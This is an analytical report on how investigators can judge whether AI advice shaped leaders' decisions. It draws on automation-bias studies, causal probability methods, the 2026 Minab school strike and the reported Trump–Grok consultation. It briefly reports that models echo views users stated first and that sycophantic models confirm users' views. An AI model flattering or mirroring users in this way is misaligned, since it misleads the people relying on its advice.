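Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, and to miss what the system did not flag, an error of omission. An officer who approves a target that the system has misidentified makes an error of commission. An officer makes an error of omission if the system leaves a clinic off its list of buildings near a target and the officer doesn't check an ordinary map that shows it.

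Errors of omission are harder to investigate because the log contains no false statement to compare with the decision. The investigator has to find out what the officer normally checked and whether they checked it this time.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example, because the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. But the crew may have misread or overlooked the system's data rather than distrusted it.

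Both terms describe a mismatch between how much someone relies on a system and how reliable it is. A leader who checks good advice and follows it shows neither bias, but the advice has still influenced the decision.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure how far a person moves towards a piece of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

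Suppose a minister expects an air strike to cause 200 casualties. An AI system forecasts 80, and she settles on 140. The weight of advice is (140 − 200) ÷ (80 − 200) = 0.5, because she moved half of the way from her estimate to the forecast. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, 1 would mean she adopted it in full, and a negative weight would mean she moved away from it.

In an experiment, the researchers collect the first estimate before they show the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which people playing city managers make a forecast, receive advice from an AI system or a human expert, and then make a final forecast. In a real inquiry, the first estimate is usually the missing number. If the investigator knows only that the AI system said 80 and the minister finally said 140, her weight of advice could be almost anything:

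| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 140 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 80 | 140 | 0.14 |
| 140 | 80 | 140 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 140 | −2 |

Perfect agreement between the minister's final estimate and the AI system's is no more informative. If both are 80, she may have abandoned her own figure of 200, or she may have thought 80 all along. The investigator therefore needs an estimate the minister made before the output appeared, perhaps in a draft order, a message to a colleague or the prompt itself.

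Even when all three numbers are known, the formula attributes the whole change in the estimate to the advice. If a general telephoned between the two estimates, the call may have caused some of the change. The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who moves from 200 to 180 after advice of 190 scores 2, although the change is small. The formula also misses any change in confidence, which may matter more than the estimate. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers instead count how often people switch their answer after seeing the advice.

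### Officers and officials

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each person saw ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each, and in most rounds then received a recommendation described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice was described as coming from AI, the estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

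Kahn and colleagues later gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include trials in which the AI system was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

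Military education may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. The statistical analysis adjusts for this difference in skill.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI system agreed with the cadet from the start. A cadet who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The paper counts 516 trials, close to the total of about 519 expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds.

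Officials do not always trust an algorithm's advice more than a person's. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had made them wary.

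*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined real decisions by staff who used a computer-generated risk score to screen calls to a child-welfare hotline. When a fault made the tool display wrong scores, the staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each family, and a leader reading a one-page summary may lack similar background information.

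### Doctors using language models

Much of the recent evidence on professionals and language models comes from medicine, where researchers can compare answers with a known diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

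The doctors also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, and their reliance differed sharply depending on what they concluded:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was wrong and the model right: the doctor adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The doctor was right and the model wrong: the doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

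The second row is based on only 48 decisions. Causation could also run partly the other way, because a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. An investigator should still recover both the AI system's answer and any sources the leader saw beside it.

Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Because the first group had good advice, this gap combines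 the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of useful advice, and it doesn't show how the doctors would have done with no advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study of breast X-rays that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

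In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI system was right or agreed with the expert, whereas the radiologists' figures cover only wrong suggestions. An inquiry that quotes a rate of automation bias should say what the rate is a percentage of.

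### Studies that found little or no effect

Good advice can also leave decisions unchanged. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access, yet access to it helped little. The doctors who had access may have distrusted its answers or not known how to question it.

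*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for influence in real consultations. A chatbot prepared material about some patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers then tested whether a computer could identify these patients from the doctors' notes, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but a comparison of whole groups can miss a few decisions that the chatbot changed.

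The stakes may also affect how much people rely on advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. When ChatGPT advised pushing and gave an argument, 70% said yes, compared with 27% when it advised against pushing. Advice without an argument had about the same effect. However, the participants' answers had no consequences for anyone.

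In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity. Donations did not differ detectably among those who talked to a language model, a human adviser or nobody. Yet participants rated the human and AI advisers differently on how much the advice had changed their minds. A leader's enthusiasm for a chatbot, or even a statement that it was persuasive, is therefore weak evidence that it changed the leader's decision.

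### What raises and lowers reliance

People skip independent checks most when their attention is stretched, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Time pressure alone has a less consistent effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger when they did.

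The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An investigator should therefore find out how long it would have taken the leader to verify the advice, and who could have done it.

**Expertise.** The radiologists' results suggest that experience partly protects against automation bias. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Experts can also rely on advice too little. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that national-security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and that this hurt their accuracy.

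**Apparent reliability.** The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, found that people agreed with a model less often when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Explanations are not a dependable safeguard, because they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

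*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people revise their judgement of whether someone is over or under 21 after a simple AI recommendation. They tended to stick to their first view, gave the advice more or less weight depending on confidence, and reacted differently to advice that confirmed their view than to advice that contradicted it. A sycophantic model's advice will more often confirm the user's view.

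Earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. That expectation may protect a minister who faces questions in parliament more than an analyst whose name never appears on the report.

One of the best tests found no clear benefit from writing down a view before seeing the advice, even though doing so should make the advice easier to resist. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work with a customised GPT-4 system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Average scores were 85% when the AI system went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

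The order affected the AI system more visibly. Its answers included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of a sample of cases where it went first, and in 48% of cases where the doctor went first and it could see the doctor's answers. If a leader states a view before asking for a second opinion, the system may therefore repeat that view. Stating a view first still helps an investigator, because it leaves a record of what the leader thought before the advice.

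### From an average to one person

An inquiry can use an average effect as a starting probability. Suppose a dated note shows that a minister intended to wait. An AI system then wrongly tells her that a depot is unguarded and recommends a strike, and within an hour she orders one. In the skin-disease study, doctors dropped a correct answer after wrong advice in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. The inquiry uses this figure as the chance that such advice would change the minister's mind. It also estimates from her past conduct that, if the advice did not change her mind, there was a 10% chance that something else would within the hour.

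The probability that she changes her plan is 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.10) = 0.415. If she changes it, the probability that the advice led her to do so is 0.35 ÷ 0.415, or about 84%.

The result depends heavily on which doctors the inquiry compares the minister with. If no source seemed to support the advice, the starting figure is 8% and the final probability is about 47%. If a source did seem to support it, the starting figure is 65% and the final probability is about 95%. The result also depends heavily on the dated note. Without it, the inquiry wouldn't know that the minister changed her plan, and the experiment can't show whether she did.

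Lawyers call this step group-to-individual inference. An expert witness can tell an inquiry that people under pressure check advice less, but the inquiry needs evidence about this minister, such as a cancelled briefing or a report she never opened, to conclude that she did not check.

An average may not even describe a typical member of the group. If the average weight of advice is 0.5, everyone may have moved halfway toward the advice, or half of the people may have adopted it completely while the rest ignored it, in which case nobody behaved like the average. Similarly, the gap between 70% and 27% in the bridge experiment implies that at least 43 people in every 100 would have answered differently if ChatGPT had advised the opposite, but it doesn't show which people.

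Horowitz and Kahn tried to predict who would change their answer on an AI system's advice, using the difficulty of the task, the adviser's described reliability, and each person's practice scores, age, gender, education and country. Together, these factors accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation. Such factors can have a real effect across thousands of people and still be of very little help in explaining one decision.

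### How far the results apply to heads of government

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for national-security staff in their experiment, partly because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, not people in the White House. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but also a reason not to apply its results to a president. The results are more useful for judging an officer who approves targets from a screen, since that officer also makes many quick decisions of the same type, each with a right answer.

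A head of government usually has several advisers, a question with no agreed answer and more time than participants in the experiments. Those conditions should reduce reliance on any single source. But leaders are also busy, often know little about the subject and seldom check facts themselves, which should increase it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Leaders also choose when to consult a chatbot, whereas most experiment participants see the advice whether they want it or not. Someone who seeks advice may be more open to it, or may only want support for a decision already made. Unlike most of the other experiments, the city-manager game tests this choice separately, by making players enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI system.

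These studies also used older models than those leaders use in late 2026. The skin-disease study used Llama 4 Scout, and the trial in Pakistan used GPT-4o. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may check them less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

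An investigator can therefore rely on experiments more for the direction of an effect than for its size. The investigator can reasonably expect a tired minister with no time to check an AI system's advice to rely on it more than a rested minister with a full staff would, but can't assume that the difference will be the same size as it was among radiologists.

The leader's own history, where it exists, is a better guide than any figure from a study of doctors. Suppose the logs and dated messages show that an AI system had disagreed 12 times with a view the leader had already put in writing, and that the leader then changed course 9 times. The starting probability would be about 75%. Twelve cases is a small sample, though, and other advisers may have caused some of the changes. The investigator should also check that the 12 include consultations the leader had no reason to save or mention.

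## Would the decision have been the same without the advice?

To find that AI advice was decisive, an inquiry has to estimate what the leader would have decided without it. It should begin by identifying what would have replaced the advice. A minister who had not asked a chatbot might have telephoned a general, read an old briefing paper or decided alone. Officers without a targeting system would have compiled their list by hand, more slowly but from the same database. The answer can differ for each alternative, so the inquiry should choose the most likely one and name it in its finding. Comparing the system with a better one that would have caught an error measures the harm done by the fault. It doesn't show how much the advice influenced the leader, who may have relied just as heavily on either system.

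### Evidence of what the leader would have done

A plan or statement from before the consultation is usually the best place to start. If a minister signed a draft order for an air strike on Monday and asked an AI system about it on Tuesday, she would probably have gone ahead without the advice. An order that names the target, the hour and the aircraft is better evidence than a remark that something has to be done. But even a detailed plan doesn't prove that the leader would have acted. Armed forces keep plans for wars that no government intends to fight, and a leader who has signed an order can start to doubt it. The AI's reassurance may have stopped her from cancelling. The investigator should therefore look for signs of doubt between the plan and the consultation, and check whether an earlier consultation influenced the plan.

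Other advisers' recommendations are also evidence. If the general and the intelligence chief had both recommended the strike by Monday evening, and she usually followed their advice, she had enough reason to approve it without the AI system. Their advice is much weaker evidence if they had seen the system's output, or if they were telling her what they thought she wanted to hear. An adviser's silence is harder to interpret. A general who agreed with the AI assessment may have said nothing because it already contained his argument, and he would have spoken up without it. Speaking notes he wrote before the meeting could show this.

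The leader's past choices give a rough probability that she would have made the same decision without the advice. Suppose the minister received eight requests to strike similar depots before her office had an AI system, and she approved five. This suggests a chance of about 63% that she would have approved the latest request unaided, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 90%. The estimate also depends on which cases the investigator counts as similar, and adding or dropping two can change it a great deal. Leaders also change, so if her last strike killed civilians, that case may be a better guide than the other seven.

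An inquiry can find more cases in comparable decisions that other people made without AI, such as those of army units that had not yet received the system. But these units probably differ in other ways. An army tends to give new software to its busiest units first, or to introduce it when a war begins, and either could explain why units with the software order more strikes. An accidental interruption allows a fairer comparison. If the system fails for a week while the war continues unchanged, the decisions from that week show what the same officers do without it.

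A panel avoids the problem of unlike groups because the inquiry controls who sees the advice. The inquiry recruits people who are qualified to make the decision, gives them all the same file, and randomly selects half to receive the AI output as well. If the groups are large enough, the advice is the only important difference between them. Panel members must not know how the real decision turned out, because people who know that a strike went wrong tend to believe they would have foreseen it. To keep members from recognizing the case, the inquiry may have to change the names and mix it in with several others. It also has to remove any briefing paper that repeats the AI output from the shared file, or both groups will receive the advice.

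The members of even a well-run panel don't share the leader's history with the general or her fear of looking weak, and no lives depend on their choices.

### The probability of necessity

In 1999, the computer scientist Judea Pearl formally defined the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. For an inquiry, this is the chance that a leader who was advised to strike, and did so, would not have struck without the advice.

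Suppose, in an invented example, that a panel considers a proposed strike. Among members who see an AI recommendation to strike, 60% order it. Among those who don't see the recommendation, 45% order it. If the two groups are comparable and the advice never deters anyone, then:

probability of necessity = (rate with advice − rate without advice) ÷ rate with advice = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 0.60 = 0.25

Of every 60 people who strike after receiving the advice, 45 would have struck anyway and the advice persuaded the other 15. If one of the 60 is picked at random, there is therefore a one in four chance that their decision depended on the advice.

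The assumption that the advice deters nobody may be wrong. A recommendation to strike could put off someone who distrusts AI systems, or who notices how weak the stated reasons are. The advice must then have persuaded more than 15 people, because it also has to make up for those it deterred. The table shows the two extremes for every 100 people:

| How the person would decide | Advice deters nobody | Advice deters as many as possible |
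|---|---|---|
| Strikes with or without the advice | 45 | 5 |
| Strikes only with the advice | 15 | 55 |
| Strikes only without the advice | 0 | 40 |
| Never strikes | 40 | 0 |
| **Total who strike if advised** | 60 | 60 |
| **Total who strike if not advised** | 45 | 45 |

Both columns produce the same panel results, but in the right-hand column the probability of necessity is 55 ÷ 60, or about 0.92. Without the assumption, the inquiry can say only that this probability is between 0.25 and 0.92. In general, the upper limit is the share of unadvised people who don't strike divided by the share of advised people who do, capped at 1.

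The inquiry can narrow this range by asking panel members in the advised group for their view before and after they see the advice. If 3 in every 100 switch from striking to waiting after a recommendation to strike, the advice must have persuaded 18 to strike, and the probability of necessity is 18 ÷ 60, or 0.30. But stating a view first may change how people respond.

A civil court requires a probability above 50%. The formula gives that result only if the advice persuaded more people than would have ordered the strike anyway, which means the advice must more than double the rate of strikes. If 45% would order the strike without the advice, more than 90% would have to order it with the advice. If more than half would order it without the advice, the rate cannot double.

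American courts have used the same arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families who claimed that Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, had caused birth defects to show that it more than doubled the risk. This rule is stricter than it looks, because the formula gives the lowest possible probability that the advice was decisive. A doubled rate is therefore enough to show that the advice was probably decisive, even if it deterred some people. But a smaller increase doesn't show that the advice was probably not decisive unless it deterred very few people or none.

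Small panels make all these figures unreliable. With 40 people in each group, a measured gap of 15 percentage points is compatible with a true gap from about −7 to +37 points, so the advice might have had no effect. With 200 in each group, the true gap would probably be between 5 and 25 points.

Using real decisions instead of a panel creates a different problem, because leaders who already favour a strike may be more likely to consult a chatbot for reassurance. Suppose that leaders who consulted one would have struck 55% of the time without it, compared with 45% for leaders who did not consult one. The probability of necessity then falls from 0.25 to about 0.08 (0.05 ÷ 0.60).

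### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Raskin and Garcia cited this strike in their letter to Trump. The fullest account of its causes is an investigation Bloomberg published in September, based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) also reports Bloomberg's findings and puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

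Other sources give different death tolls. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, counts 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a clinic worker. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead and estimates a total of between 157 and 168, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. But Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, including adults.

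The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The US military's main target database still classified the site as a Guard facility.

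Bloomberg reported that an American analyst detected changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database. A US official told the Associated Press (AP) that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but that the people who develop targets did not know. The accounts may describe the same note, but they differ on what the analyst understood. A note about a new wall would have given a planner a reason to check the site again, while a note that mentioned a school should have led anyone who read it to take the building off the list.

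US Central Command, which carried out the attack, prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance. Officials involved in the inquiry said the Minab site was fed into Maven as a potential target, still with its old classification, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past wars, staff took hours to prepare such a list, but Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

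Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that AI tools helped his staff sift large amounts of data in seconds. He also said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement bears on who is responsible but does little to settle whether Maven influenced the decision, because an officer can approve a recommendation without checking it.

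### Overreliance on AI or a failure that needed none

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed a series of smaller failures, including overreliance on AI. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked the record. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

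Both sides have reasons to favor their own account. Palantir wants to keep its contracts, and military officials may find it easier to admit that staff trusted a machine too much than that commanders were reckless. The officials' account is still the better evidence on this point, because they were directly involved in the inquiry and criticized Centcom's own personnel. However, they remained anonymous and said they could share only limited information.

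The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof instead argues, in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Lawfare, 2026), that the cause was a "deeply flawed decision-making process" for choosing targets. She compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021. In her view, operators in both earlier strikes interpreted ambiguous information as confirmation that the target was legitimate.

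Officials made similar arguments soon after the Minab strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that they told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied Maven with stale data. These statements deserve less weight than the later ones because investigators did not submit their findings to Centcom until April.

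CNN's reporting supports Crootof more strongly. According to Cohen, important military databases carried warnings that some of the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly outdated, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. People who disregarded such warnings might well have approved the same target without Maven. But if Maven imported the records without the warnings, officers further down the line never had the chance to heed them.

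The two explanations conflict less than their headlines suggest. Crootof herself writes that AI allows bad data to cause harm at unprecedented speed and scale, and she lists automation bias among the risks. She is mainly concerned with what the Pentagon should reform, and a bad process can include trusting software with a check it was not designed to do.

### Would the missiles have hit the school without Maven?

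The inquiry first has to decide what would have replaced Maven. Most realistically, Centcom's staff would have prepared the target list by hand, using the same database. They might have faced the same deadline and had to rush or prepare fewer targets. Or commanders might have had to spread the attack over more days because the staff worked more slowly.

Earlier plans suggest that the military would probably have attacked the compound without a recommendation from Maven. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, and the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the AP's analysis. It is less certain that planners would have included the school building. An investigator should compare the list that staff entered into Maven with the list that came out, and check whether the building appeared in older plans for a war with Iran.

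Other advisers might have objected, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. The people best placed to object were the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by about 90%, leaving Centcom with one instead of ten, and none of these specialists reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who say that the programme Hegseth scrapped would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. That claim covers many strikes, so it could be true even if a review would have missed this school. Wes Bryant, a former member of one of the specialist teams, told the AP that the Pentagon's list of protected sites was out of date.

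The strikes in Afghanistan are imperfect comparisons because the operators misread what was happening on the ground. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 is a closer comparison. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. Three people died. So an outdated record can lead to the bombing of a protected building even without an AI system. But a few known errors don't show how often this happens. To find out, an inquiry would need to know how many outdated records staff caught and how many they missed, both with Maven and without it.

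Comparing error rates could also miss part of Maven's influence. If officers make one such mistake in every 1,000 targets whatever tools they use, a system that lets them prepare more targets will still lead to more mistakes. Suppose Centcom's staff could have prepared only 400 of the 1,000 first-day targets by hand. If they had chosen those 400 at random, the school would have had a 60% chance of being left off the list. The real chance was probably lower because the Guard's navy was a priority.

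A delay might have saved the children even if the missiles had still hit the building. Teachers began calling parents to collect their children after bombs started falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning, and at 10:15 Iranian state media announced that schools across the country would close. If the strike had come that evening or the next day, the school would probably have been almost empty. An inquiry into the deaths therefore has to examine the timing of the strike as well as the target. Maven made the pace possible, but the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming attack.

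A panel could help separate the effect of the software from that of the deadline. The inquiry would give targeting officers a set of invented sites. A few of the sites would have outdated records, along with satellite images showing what had changed. Half of the officers would use Maven and half would work by hand, and within each half some would have minutes and others hours. If officers with hours usually caught the errors and those with minutes did not, with or without Maven, the deadline would be the more important cause. The inquiry could conclude that Maven was more likely than not decisive only if officers using it approved the outdated sites more than twice as often as those working by hand under the same deadline. This threshold assumes that Maven never helped anyone catch an error.

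On the published evidence, the stale record was almost certainly decisive, since none of the American accounts suggests that planners would have chosen the building if they had known it was a school. Maven's recommendation very likely contributed to the building's place on the first-day list, and staff's overreliance on the system likely contributed to their failure to catch the error. Officers working by hand with the same database and deadline would probably not have spared the school. If they had also had the hours that such work used to take, there is a roughly even chance that someone would have looked at the satellite images and noticed the football pitch. Confidence in the judgements about Maven is low because they rest largely on anonymous officials' descriptions of a report that the public cannot read.

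### The Pentagon's report

The Pentagon had not published its conclusions by 27 November 2026, ABC Color reported. An investigator from outside Centcom had submitted findings in April. A US official told CNN that Centcom then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers later told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times.

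The inquiry's interviews with service members would be especially useful for judging Maven's influence, because they could show what each person expected the system to check. Cohen reports that Centcom has allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews. By early July, Centcom had also not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another source said both could have run at the same time.

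Congress has tried to force the report's release through the annual defence bill. The Senate's draft would restrict Hegseth's travel spending until the department releases certain information (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The bill was still in final negotiations in early December (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). The House provision is weak because the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon maintained that its investigation was still under way.

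## When there is no record of the consultation

When an investigator has no log and no named witness, they first have to decide whether anyone consulted an AI system. One example is the report that President Trump asked Grok about Venezuela shortly before US forces captured Nicolás Maduro.

### Four reasons for a missing log

A log can be missing because nobody consulted an AI system, nothing logged the consultation, a person or an automatic rule deleted the log, or whoever has it is withholding it.

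| Reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No consultation took place | Everyone who was in the room denies it separately, and a search of the likely accounts, devices and bills finds nothing | Network records show contact with a chatbot's servers at the time, or a witness knows details of the answer |
| Nothing recorded it | The user had turned off the chat history, or the employer its logging, before the event | The same account kept other chats from that day |
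| Someone or something erased it | An audit log shows a deletion, a shared link no longer opens, or a colleague's message quotes an answer that the account no longer holds | The provider's copy matches the account |
| The holder is withholding it | The holder claims privilege, or lists the document without producing it | The holder describes a thorough search on oath and says it found nothing |

A reply such as "we hold no record" is compatible with any of the first three reasons. It is also compatible with the fourth if the reply is untrue or relies on a narrow definition of "record".

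A record can also be missing from one holder's files but not another's, or missing for different reasons. If a president consults an AI system on a visitor's phone, the White House may never have recorded the chat and the provider may have erased its copy, while the visitor still has it.

### What TIME reported about Trump and Grok

The claim about Trump comes from *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile published on 1 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), an official who was present told TIME about a secret Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and said that many Venezuelans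 would likely celebrate his downfall.

At the time, US forces were attacking Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of smuggling drugs. They seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and celebrations followed. TIME, citing "officials", wrote that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

Nobody has published the exchange. The description of Grok's answer is TIME's paraphrase of what one person remembered, so the part that Raskin and Garcia's letter puts in quotation marks comes from press coverage, not from Grok. The public also doesn't know the date of the meeting, whose device or account was used, who typed the questions, or what Musk said while Trump was asking them.

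The claim became stronger as others repeated it. TechCrunch's headline said Grok "reportedly" encouraged Trump to capture Maduro. Truthout went further with the title *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela* (2026). *След тайна среща с Мъск* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, credited TIME with the idea that Grok may have persuaded Trump to act. The Spanish news agency EFE was more careful, noting that TIME's information does not indicate that Grok directly recommended the capture, as relayed in Antena 3's *Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat pe Grok cum ar reacționa venezuelenii*. An investigator should work from the earliest version of such a claim, because later versions can add a conclusion without new evidence.

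### Weighing an anonymous source

TIME presumably knows who its source is, but readers can't check the source's record or motives. They can still consider how the source knew, when the source spoke and whether anyone else confirms the account.

This source was in the room, but TIME published the account about ten months later, when everyone knew people had celebrated. Knowing how something turned out can distort the memory of a forecast. In 1975, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported an experiment in which students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Grok may have given a mixed answer, and the official may have remembered the part that came true.

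The source's motive is unclear. The story is good publicity for Grok, but it also makes Trump look as if he relied on a friend's chatbot before a military operation. The source could have wanted either effect, or could simply have been worried about how the president makes decisions.

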